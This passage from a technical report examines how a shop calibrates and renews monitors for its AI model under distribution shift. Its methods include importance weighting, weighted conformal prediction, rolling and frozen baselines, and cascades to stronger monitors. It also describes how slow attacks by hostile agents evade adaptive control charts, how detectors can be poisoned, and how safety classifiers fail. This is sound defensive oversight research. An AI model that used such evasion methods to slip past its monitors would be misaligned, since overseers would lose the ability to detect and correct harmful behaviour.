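Importance weights could in principle also correct the main weakness of replay, which is that the old assistant's conversations are not the ones the new assistant would have. In the notation used earlier, a context is a product of E terms for users and tools and π terms for the model. If users and tools respond in the same way to the same history, the E terms cancel, and the weight of a context with two earlier replies is

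w(c₃) = [π_new(a₁ | c₁) ÷ π_old(a₁ | c₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | c₂) ÷ π_old(a₂ | c₂)]

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. The shop can calculate these, rather than estimate them, by running both models on the archived text.

In the earlier example, the old assistant asks for an order number in 90 percent of first replies and the new one in 30 percent. Archived conversations that contain the question get a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or one-third, and the others get 0.70 ÷ 0.10, or 7. The average weight is 1, as it should be. The average squared weight, called the second moment, is 0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5. The effective sample size is roughly the number of conversations divided by the second moment, so 10,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 2,000 after a single reply.

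Small differences between the models compound over many steps. Suppose the old model makes a certain choice 50 percent of the time and the new one makes it 61 percent of the time. The second moment of the weight for that step is about 1.05. Over 100 independent steps it is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, so the variance of an estimate is roughly 130 times as large as without weighting. An archive of 10,000 conversations would have an effective sample size of about 76. If each step is one token, 100 steps are a short paragraph. Two closely related models may differ much less on each token, but a second moment of 1.001 per token still grows to about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens.

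The estimate will also usually be too low. With the 50 and 61 percent choices, more than half of the archived conversations have a weight below 0.09, and rare conversations with very large weights bring the average up to 1. If the archive contains none of these rare conversations, the estimate is too low and the calculated effective sample size is too high. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. It also proves that the estimate from a single run shrinks to zero almost surely as the run gets longer, even though the average over all possible runs stays correct.

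Researchers who train language models on text from earlier versions have the same problem. They often weight each token only by its own ratio, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes. This keeps the weights stable but does not reweight the old model's prefixes, so it would not correct the weakness of replay.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by estimating how often each model visits each state. This works best when runs keep returning to the same states. Full transcripts almost never repeat, so the shop would have to replace each one with a short summary, such as the topic and the number of failed tool calls, and hope the summary contains everything that affects the outcome.

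The product formula fails if users and tools have also changed. If customers have learned to describe late parcels as damaged, the E terms no longer cancel. The weight must then include the ratio of the new and old probabilities of each customer message, which the shop has no model to calculate. Reweighting also cannot add behavior that the old assistant never showed, such as retrying a failed refund.

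### Conformal prediction with weights

A weighted estimate gives the false positive rate at a given threshold. To choose a new threshold with a guarantee, the shop can use weighted conformal prediction.

In its usual form, conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. Suppose a courier's model predicts delivery times, and its 90th smallest absolute error on 99 past deliveries was 1.5 days. If it predicts four days for a new parcel, the method gives a range of 2.5 to 5.5 days. If the new delivery is exchangeable with the past ones, the range contains the true time with probability at least 90 percent. This probability is called coverage. The method works with any score that measures how badly an answer fits, and it keeps every answer whose score is at or below a threshold, which is 1.5 days in this example. A monitor's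 threshold comes from the same calculation applied to the scores of harmless conversations.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extend the method to a shift in the inputs. They give each of the n validation contexts a share of the total weight, where c_new is the new context:

p_i = w(c_i) ÷ [w(c₁) + … + w(c_n) + w(c_new)]

The new context gets the remaining share, and the method treats its score as infinitely high because it is still unknown. For a 5 percent false positive budget, the threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of all contexts scoring at or below it add up to 95 percent. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary threshold. The weights only need to be correct relative to each other, because multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the shares.

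In the shop's example, a long validation conversation counts as much toward the 5 percent limit as 42 short ones. If the long conversations had the highest scores, the threshold for a new long conversation would be the 16th highest score in the reference, instead of the 500th. If the reference contained only 5 long conversations, each would have a weight of 600, and a new long conversation alone would have 5.7 percent of the total weight. No finite threshold could then guarantee the 5 percent limit, so the monitor could never flag a long conversation.

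Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, which have five input variables. The target coverage was 90 percent:

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

With the true weights, coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift. Coverage varied about as much when the researchers cut the unweighted sample to the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explains the difference.

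The estimated weights came from a classifier trained to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the shifted set, the weight is proportional to p ÷ (1 − p). One type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so its probabilities were limited to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Lei and Candès showed that coverage falls short by at most half the average absolute error in the weights, and *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) extends this result. If the shop believes that 20 percent of production conversations are long when the true share is 30 percent, coverage could fall short by up to 10 percentage points, and the false positive rate could be as high as 15 percent instead of 5 percent.

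A small labelled sample from production can reveal bad weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the scores in such a sample with the weighted validation scores, using a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A clear difference means the weights are wrong, outcomes for the same context have changed, or both. Finding no difference doesn't rule out either problem, because some changes leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

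Weighting contexts can't correct a change in how a model responds to the same input. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows this with models that answer questions under pressure from other models. The questions are the same in calibration and testing, so every weight is 1 and weighting has no effect. This report counts the other models' messages as part of the context, which makes the change a context shift. But the messages come from an attacker who can change them at will, so they have no fixed distribution from which to calculate weights.

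Taufiq and colleagues do handle one kind of changed response, the kind caused by a new policy, such as a new rule for recommending items to users. They weight each past case by how much more likely its outcome is under the new policy. This requires estimating how likely each outcome is after each action. For the shop, that would mean predicting how customers react to each possible reply.

### When earlier data influence later contexts

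Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the production distribution doesn't depend on the particular examples in the reference. This assumption fails if the shop trains its assistant on the reference conversations, because the assistant then influences which contexts appear in production.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. In their main example, an engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses the model to choose a new protein. The choice depends on the measurements, but each protein's brightness does not change.

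Their method treats each measured protein in turn as if it were the new one. It removes that protein from the training data, adds the new protein with a possible brightness, and retrains the model. The removed protein's weight is the probability that the retrained model would have led the engineer to choose it, divided by its probability in the original data. Both probabilities are often known exactly in protein design because the engineer sets the sampling rules, whereas the shop doesn't control how customers write messages.

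With enough data, the shop can train the assistant on one set of conversations and calibrate the monitor on another. It can then treat the trained assistant as fixed. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that this leaves an ordinary covariate shift, for which the simpler weights are enough. This is another reason to keep threshold data separate from training data.

The dependence returns if the shop repeats the cycle and adds each round of production data to the reference. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) defines multistep feedback covariate shift, in which each new input can depend on all the data before it. The paper proves that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution that has a probability density, but calculating them can require knowing that density and summing over every possible ordering of the data.

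For the multistep case, they therefore use only the most recent steps. With 32 initial points and ten further steps, an exact calculation would involve about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms, while looking back only three steps would reduce this to about 69,000. In tests on protein design, looking back three or four steps kept coverage at or above the target for all ten steps, while earlier methods fell below it. However, some of the resulting ranges were infinitely wide and therefore uninformative. Limiting how far the algorithm could move from the original data prevented this.

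All these guarantees assume that the outcome for a given input stays the same, but they make different demands on the weights:

| Method | What new inputs may depend on | Weights needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | Nothing; old and new cases are exchangeable | None |
| Weighted conformal prediction | A new distribution that does not depend on the reference data | True ratio for each input, up to a common factor |
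| Feedback covariate shift | The training data | True ratio for every retrained model |
| Multistep feedback covariate shift | All earlier data | True selection probabilities at every step |

### Adapting to mild shifts and raising alarms on the rest

If the weights are wrong, the shop needs to find out quickly. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with a betting test that raises an alarm when reweighting stops working. An unweighted test would also raise alarms for harmless shifts that the weights can correct.

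For each new case, the method calculates the share of the total weight that belongs to cases with higher scores, with ties broken at random. If the weights are right and outcomes for the same context haven't changed, this share, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that it isn't, and each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Betting on unusually high scores means choosing ε = −1, so a case with p = 0.1 multiplies wealth by 1.4 and a case with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As in other betting tests, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent if the assumptions hold.

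At first, all the weights are equal. A second betting test looks only at the inputs, and when it finds a shift, WATCH begins to train a classifier and update the weights as new cases arrive. The two tests together indicate what has happened:

| Test on inputs alone | Weighted test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | No alarm | A mild shift that the weights have corrected |
| Shift | Alarm | A shift too large for the weights to correct |
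| No shift | Alarm | A change in the outcome for the same input |

In an experiment on medical spending data, the unweighted test raised alarms after a harmless shift, while the weighted test adapted and raised none. On photographs, the weighted test raised no alarm for slight changes in brightness but did raise one when the changes were severe and only 30 percent of the images were unaltered. When outcomes changed instead, the weighted test detected the change in the medical data after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for a betting test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks errors directly.

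In these experiments, the method used the true outcome of every case. The shop can't label every conversation, but it could use the monitor's score for each reply as the outcome. If only the weighted test then raised an alarm, that would suggest the assistant had begun to reply differently (model change). It would not show whether the monitor had begun to miss more harm.

The limit on false alarms holds only while the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm may mean that the classifier is poor rather than that the shift is extreme. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theory after publication, adding the condition that a new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. Successive turns in one conversation break this condition because each reply depends on what came just before, so the shop would do better to count each conversation as one case. The researchers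 tested WATCH on tables and images, and left language models and agents to future work.

### When estimated weights collapse

The airfoil experiment had five input variables, but an embedding of a conversation can have thousands of dimensions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates weights from prompt embeddings because estimating them from raw text would be infeasible. It warns that the weights can become very uneven when the shift is large.

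Leong found a worse failure while testing weighted conformal prediction on four safety classifiers. The method was meant to produce sets of verdicts ("safe", "unsafe" or both) that contained the right one 90 percent of the time. To estimate the weights after a shift, another classifier compared the embeddings of 300 reference prompts with those of new prompts. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows the results when the new prompts were paraphrased harmful requests, with coverage in percentage points.

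| Safety classifier | Embedding dimensions | Coverage lost in the shift | Coverage regained by weighting | Effective sample size (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 768 | 51.5 | 39.0 | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 768 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4,096 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 3,584 | 72.5 | 0.5 | 300 |

For three of the four, weighting achieved almost nothing. The classifier that estimated the weights had separated the reference prompts from the new ones perfectly, so it gave every reference prompt a probability p close to 0 of being new, and the weight p ÷ (1 − p) was also close to 0. Leong's lower limit raised all these weights to 0.1. Making the weights equal kept the effective sample size as high as it could be, but the method no longer favored the reference prompts that resembled the new traffic.

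Some of the small gains at an effective sample size of 300 do not come from adaptation either. The reference weights add up to 30, and Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1. This moves the threshold from about the 90th percentile of the reference scores to the 93rd, whatever the prompts contain. The fixed weight also means that the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues does not apply, because their method uses the new input's own weight.

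Perfect separation can happen even without a shift. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups totaling 500 points, because there are more dimensions than points. Leong checked this by splitting ordinary Text-Moderation prompts at random into groups of 300 and 200. The classifier sorted 94 percent of its training examples correctly, but on held-out examples its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. The effective sample size fell to 147, and 30 percent of the weights hit the lower limit, although the true weights were all equal.

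Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions solved much of the problem in the one kind of shift where Leong tested it, a switch to public jailbreaks. Leong used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. The effective sample sizes fell from 300 to 19.6 and 85.0, respectively, which was an improvement here because it meant the weights had begun to differ. With 64 dimensions the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both models.

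These gains are weak evidence that the new weights were accurate. The reference prompts were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so the mix of labels changed along with the text. Coverage can also rise just because more sets contain both verdicts, and Leong did not measure how often that happened. For DeBERTa, weighting on the jailbreaks raised coverage to 98.5 percent, above its 91 percent before the shift, which suggests that the weights overcorrected.

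The shop can check for a collapse by testing the weight-estimating classifier on conversations it wasn't trained on. If the classifier separates the two groups well in training but not in this test, it has overfitted, and fewer dimensions or more data should help. If it also separates them almost perfectly in the test, the reference may contain few contexts like those in production. Reducing the dimensions could then produce plausible weights by discarding the differences that matter. The shop can also check the average weight, which should be near 1 after correcting for the sizes of the two groups. In Leong's collapsed cases, it was about 0.1 before any correction.

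It is often safer to weight by a few features that the shop understands, such as length, language and topic. Bista and colleagues suggest importance weighting for a phishing filter when the share of emails with full headers differs between calibration and use. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that a few features are enough only if the shift affects just those features and the rest of the input has the same distribution as before once they are fixed. Suppose the shop weights by length alone, and long conversations in production often contain failed lookups that its 100 long validation conversations lack. The weighted data would then have the right share of long conversations, but the estimated false positive rate could still be wrong.

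## Renewing the reference without absorbing slow harmful change

Reweighting can only reuse contexts that the reference already contains, so a shop whose traffic keeps changing eventually has to collect new contexts. Each time the shop renews the reference, it changes what the monitor treats as normal. If the assistant's behavior has slowly worsened, the new reference may include the worse behavior, and the monitor may stop reacting to it.

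### Frozen, replaced and rolling references

The shop labels a frozen reference once, before release, and never changes it, so it can always compare today's assistant with the one it approved. But when customers begin asking about insurance, harmless conversations may keep raising alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

The shop could instead replace the reference every three months. This requires new labels each time, and the reference still goes out of date between replacements. A harmful change that begins shortly before a replacement can also enter the new reference unnoticed. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) measures this risk in a council of language models, one of which turns hostile. It estimates each member's pattern of answers from two labelled periods and compares the estimates. Chance alone produced a difference of about 0.033. The difference was 0.074 when the hostile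 member had been hostile for a fifth of the second period, but only 0.036 when it had been hostile for a tenth. Replacing the reference more often shortens the time such a change can stay hidden, but the change can still be missed.

A rolling reference consists of the most recent traffic, such as the last four weeks. Staff can't label all of it, so the shop has to assume that nearly all of it is harmless. Suppose the shop sets its threshold to flag the highest-scoring 5 percent of recent conversations. If harmful conversations grow to 10 percent of traffic, the monitor will flag at most half of them, however well it ranks them.

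*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies detectors that learn continuously from new data. An attacker can "poison" such a detector with specially made examples until something malicious looks normal. A detector that keeps all past data is harder to shift because each new example counts for less, but it also adjusts more slowly to legitimate changes.

### Why adapting to change lets slow attackers through

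*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates this trade-off with a simulated group of five agents that learn from one another. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini and store answers to 50 questions. Forty of the answers never change, while the other ten change from time to time, like the weather. In each round, every agent asks another agent five questions. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20 percent accuracy on the questions whose answers change, so the group has to keep changing to stay useful.

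The monitor puts questions to all the agents and reduces their answers to one number, S, for the whole group. It then applies a control chart, a method from factory quality control, which raises an alarm when

|S − m| > k × s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of S in a reference period, and k sets how far S may move from m. The fixed chart calculated m and s once, from rounds 100 to 300. As the agents learned, S moved away from m and the chart raised repeated false alarms. The adaptive chart recalculated m and s from the latest 200 rounds and largely avoided these false alarms.

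Helm and colleagues then made one agent hostile from round 400. It began answering other agents with a fixed phrase, eventually 75 percent of the time. The adaptive chart raised several alarms when the agent reached that rate within 10 rounds. When the increase took 800 rounds, the chart's limits moved with S, which mostly stayed inside them. The slow attack also did more lasting harm to the other agents' accuracy, which partly recovered after the sudden attack.

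The adaptive chart fails because adding the same amount to every value of S leaves (S − m)/s unchanged. The chart can therefore detect a sudden, lasting shift only during the w rounds it takes for shifted values to fill the window. After that, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate.

A patient attacker can evade detection even with that window. Suppose an attack needs D hostile answers in total, and the attacker spreads them over L windows. Each round then contains D ÷ (L × w) hostile answers on average. As L grows, the change within any one window shrinks towards zero, but the total stays the same. Helm and colleagues prove that, with enough hostile agents, such an attack can move the group by any amount up to a ceiling that depends on the system, while keeping the chance of an alarm as close as the attacker likes to the false alarm rate. The proof assumes that damage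 grows in proportion to the number of hostile answers and that, without an attack, S would vary independently around a constant mean. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption did not hold even in their simulation.

A fixed chart has the opposite weakness. If a legitimate change moves the average of S past a limit, more than half of the later values will typically fall outside that limit. The chart will also catch a slow attack, but only once the total change is large enough.

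Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can tolerate legitimate change and also detect every attacker. Their theorem covers only adaptive control charts, though they argue less formally that a CUSUM test with a rolling reference has the same weakness. The proof also applies to a monitor that measures only how far behavior has moved. Labels showing whether the new behavior is harmful would add information that such a monitor lacks.

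Larger simulations that replaced the language model with a simple program gave mixed results on how well attacks stay hidden. In one, 100 hostile agents among 100,000 spread their phrase to 57 percent of the others without raising the alarm rate. In another, with fewer questions, a single hostile agent reached every other agent, but in networks of 1,000 or more agents the alarm rate was 1.4 to 1.8 times as high as without an attack.

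### Keeping an old baseline beside a new one

Suppose the average monitor score of the shop's conversations rises by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and the shop raises an alarm when the average differs from the baseline by 0.5 standard deviations. The table compares each week's average with three baselines, ignoring chance variation.

| Week | Against last week | Against the previous four weeks | Against the frozen reference |
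|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 (alarm) |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 (alarm) |

Comparing the score with last week's or with the average of the previous four weeks never raises an alarm. The difference from the frozen reference reaches the limit in week five. A longer rolling window would still miss a slow enough rise. If the score rises by r a week and the window covers w weeks, the difference between the current score and the window's average levels off at r × (w + 1) ÷ 2. A nine-week window would catch a rise of 0.1 a week, but catching a rise of 0.05 a week would take a 19-week window.

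Keeping both a recent and a frozen baseline makes slow harmful change harder to hide, because an attacker then has to keep the total change below 0.5, as well as the change in any one week. The recent baseline is still useful because the frozen one can keep triggering an alarm long after a change has happened. If gift questions raise the average score by 0.6 in December, both comparisons trigger an alarm. The alarm from the frozen baseline continues until January, while the alarm from the comparison with last week stops, so that comparison can detect the next sudden change.

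Some legitimate changes, such as starting to sell insurance, are permanent. Once staff confirm that the new conversations are harmless, the shop can add a second, dated reference that includes them. It should also keep the original, because otherwise the score can move by almost another 0.5 standard deviations with each renewal. After four renewals, the score could be nearly 2 standard deviations from where it started, even though each step looked acceptable.

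*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy et al., 2026) describes a production system with several baselines. At the retailer Target, a language model rates product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. The system compares the latest ratings with those from the past 7 days to find sudden changes, and the past 7 days with the past 30 to find gradual ones. It raises a warning if the average falls by 1.5 points in the first comparison or by 1 point in the second.

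Both baselines roll forward, so a slow enough decline can go undetected. If ratings fell by 0.08 points a day, the 7-day average would settle about 0.9 points below the 30-day average, just short of a warning, even though ratings were falling by 2.4 points a month. A separate check on the share of low ratings might catch this. Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured the system's detection delay or its rate of false drift alerts.

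### When the monitor or the labels change

A frozen set of conversations can also show whether the monitor itself has changed. Nesen and colleagues recommend periodically rating a fixed set of examples for this reason. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops the idea for products whose quality a language model judges. People label a set of examples before monitoring begins, and the current judge repeatedly rescores them. New traffic can't affect these examples, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed.

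Li runs one betting test on this gap, measured on the fixed examples, and another on the product's scores. If the first test raises an alarm before the second, or within a set period after it, the system attributes the change to the judge. When a different version of Gemini replaced the original judge without notice, the system identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also distorted the product's scores, the system was right in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, a significance test repeated on a rolling window, raised alarms in 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

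Human labels can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes in which people compare answers from two models and can reject both. For 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. After the researchers subtracted the change seen in pairs of other unchanged models, the rise was 0.19 points.

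The shop could check for this by mixing old conversations into each new batch for labelling, without telling staff which ones they are. Suppose staff called 4 percent of the old conversations harmful at release and now call 8 percent of them harmful. Their standard has changed, so a rise from 4 to 8 percent in new conversations would not be evidence that the assistant had become worse.

### Renewing the reference for each deployment

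A company may hope to use one reference for several assistants. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested this with a monitor that learns from successful runs what an agent's steps normally look like. The monitor reads the agent's output and records of its tool calls, and raises an alarm when unusual steps accumulate.

Dubey fitted the monitor on runs from an agent using Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to one using Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and artificially introduced failures. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75 percent of successful runs. Refitting it on the Llama agent's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Changing only the threshold could not have raised the AUROC, so the monitor needed a new model of normal behavior.

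Refitting takes 1.7 seconds, so most of the work is collecting successful runs under production conditions. Even these runs are not always enough. For a smaller Qwen model, the AUROC was only 0.556 after refitting. In a high-temperature test, the monitor raised false alarms on 36 percent of successful runs, even with a reference collected at that temperature. An agent that drifted slowly from its goal also evaded every monitor based on surprising individual steps.

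Some checks don't use a reference, so they can't absorb slow harmful change. Dubey also wrote software that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results and confirms that the agent made every required call. On 120 new runs, these checks caught 93 percent of failures and raised no false alarms on the 64 successful runs. The shop could similarly check each refund against the order record, but this kind of check can't detect manipulative advice.

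A monitor can also be renewed only in part. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) predict when a robot will fail at a task. After each attempt, they use the outcome to refit only the monitor's last layer, with a penalty for moving far from the original layer. On recorded runs of four robot models, after a switch to a new task and model version, the refitted monitor had an average AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.536 for the frozen monitor. Before the switch, the refitted monitor did worse, with 0.56 against 0.62.

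The threshold moves only after successful attempts, because only those can produce false alarms. When Jadhav and colleagues let it move after every attempt in one simulation, the monitor began treating high scores from failures as normal, and the share of failures it flagged fell from 94.1 to 29.4 percent. This approach suits robots because every attempt has a visible outcome, but the shop seldom learns whether a conversation was harmful unless someone checks it.

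### Choosing which conversations to label

A random sample represents all the shop's traffic, but it contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, of which 298 are harmful, and the monitor flags 200 of those. If staff label 2,000 randomly chosen conversations, they can expect to find about six harmful ones, including about two that the monitor missed.

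The shop can find more by dividing the conversations into groups. Suppose 3,000 unflagged conversations have embeddings far from anything in the reference, and most of the missed harm is among them:

| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful cases expected in the sample | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 500 | 50 | 4 |
| Unflagged and unfamiliar | 3,000 | 68 | 750 | 17 | 4 |
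| Unflagged and familiar | 95,000 | 30 | 750 | 0.24 | 127 |

Labeling 2,000 conversations now finds about 67 harmful ones instead of six. Each harmful conversation is weighted by the size of its group divided by the number of conversations sampled from that group, so the estimated total is still 298 on average. These weights are exact, unlike importance weights estimated from embeddings, because the shop decides how many conversations to take from each group. The last group is still a weak point because its sample will usually contain no harmful conversations, and if it contains one, the estimated total rises by 127.

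Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection grows with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero even for items that look safe. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, a less accurate risk score made the estimates less precise but did not bias them.

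Errors in the labels are harder to correct. When violations are rare, false positives from the language model that labels the items can make up much of the violation count, so Dobi and colleagues have people check a random part of the sample.

When harm is rare, error rates can remain uncertain even with a deliberate mix of cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a review that aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The reviewers struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the share of violations the scanner caught were imprecise.

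### The bias from labelling only flagged cases

If staff label only flagged conversations, they can measure how many alarms are correct but not how much harm the monitor misses. In the example above, they would find up to 200 harmful conversations and miss the other 98. The monitor would appear to catch everything, although its true detection rate is 67 percent. One of the tests by Nesen and colleagues has the same limitation. Reviewers confirmed 94 of 113 alerts about irrelevant offers, but this result doesn't show how many irrelevant offers raised no alert.

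The bias becomes worse if these labels are added to the reference. Suppose the shop adds 1,000 confirmed false alarms to its original 10,000 harmless conversations. The reference now has 1,500 conversations above the old threshold of 0.62, but a 5 percent limit on false alarms allows only 550. The threshold rises to meet that limit, so the monitor misses more harm even though traffic has not changed.

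Adding only unflagged conversations has the opposite effect. If the shop replaces its reference every month with unflagged conversations, it removes the highest-scoring 5 percent each time. After the first renewal, the 95th percentile falls and the false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. After 12 renewals, the rate would be about 49 percent. To avoid both errors, the shop needs harmless conversations from both sides of the threshold, weighted by how common they are in production.

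### Finding problems that the monitor was not built to notice

Reviewers can use users' reactions to find conversations that the monitor scores as safe. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened. The models then judge whether something ChatGPT did wrong could have caused this, and group similar problems. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

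In one example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant and wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. A monitor that scored the reply when ChatGPT wrote it would not have had that evidence.

A doubled rate helps choose cases to review, but many problems don't make users unhappy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. A shop that reviewed only conversations with unhappy customers would miss this kind of harm, as well as successful fraud, since the fraudster has no reason to complain.

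Complaints and disputed payments can take weeks to arrive, so the shop should wait before adding new conversations to the reference. It should also test the proposed reference before using it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), an agent monitor that compares prompts with stored examples, includes such a test. Users mark its alerts as right or wrong, and the software proposes new examples based on their answers. It then runs the same tests with the original and the proposed examples. The shop could do this with a fixed set of known harmful conversations and reject any renewal that causes the monitor to miss more of them. The set would not cover new kinds of harm, so the shop would have to add examples of these to it as staff found them.

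## Handling contexts that the reference does not cover

Suppose the shop starts selling insurance on Monday. Its reference contains no insurance conversations, so reweighting is impossible, and staff will need weeks to label enough new ones. Until then, the shop can pass unfamiliar conversations to a stronger monitor or a person. It can also have the assistant stop before doing anything risky, or keep the assistant's replies close to those of an older version that staff have already checked.

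### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger monitor

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every case and an expensive one on a selected few. Kramár and colleagues built one from their cyberattack probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify requests. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request.
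- If the score falls between the two, Flash decides.

The combination can beat either monitor alone because the two make different mistakes:

| Prompts | Probe's error rate | Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Attacks combined with known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
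| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe had a weighted average error rate of 2.64 percent and Flash had 2.04 percent, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. When the cascade sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash, its error fell below Flash's, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. Sending many more prompts to Flash raised the error again.

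The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues compared thresholds using test data. Another part of their paper gives the share sent to Flash as about 3 percent, rather than 8 percent. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, because sending 8 percent of calls to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as running it on everything if all prompts cost the same.

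An operator with a fixed budget can switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to get a cost between those of the two pairs. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by resending a request until it gets through. An operator who uses the pair with the lowest error does not need to randomize.

### When a confident score is wrong

A cascade selects cases where the probe is uncertain, which are not necessarily unfamiliar. Suppose a probe could read two features of a conversation, x₁ and x₂, but training gave all the weight to the first:

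probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x₁))

In the reference, x₂ is always near 0. An insurance conversation with x₁ = −4 and x₂ = 50 is far from anything in the reference, but the probe still gives it a 1.8 percent chance of being harmful, the same as if x₂ were 0. The cascade would let it through without consulting the stronger monitor.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an image classifier's confidence does not reliably show whether an input is familiar. A model trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has the features the model uses to tell dogs from cats. A blurry photograph of a cat can also make the model uncertain, even though cats are familiar.

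Measuring an input's distance from the training data in the model's own features doesn't reliably detect new contexts. Li and colleagues trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to pick out pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to chance, because training had never required the model to learn what separates dogs from cats. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved detection in larger models, but the best directions for one kind of new image worked worse for others. These experiments all used images, but training a probe only to separate fraud from ordinary refunds likewise doesn't require it to represent what is new about insurance.

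*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by a probe meant to detect conversations that could lead to harm. A chatbot had explained how to damage someone's car tires, but the probe classified the conversation as low-risk with near certainty. The conversation ranked 100th for uncertainty in a batch of 128, so a system that sent the most uncertain 20 percent to a stronger model left it out. The stronger model would have classified it correctly.

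Their alternative is a second probe that predicts how much the stronger model would improve the verdict:

value of a call = probability the stronger model gives the right answer − probability the first probe gives it

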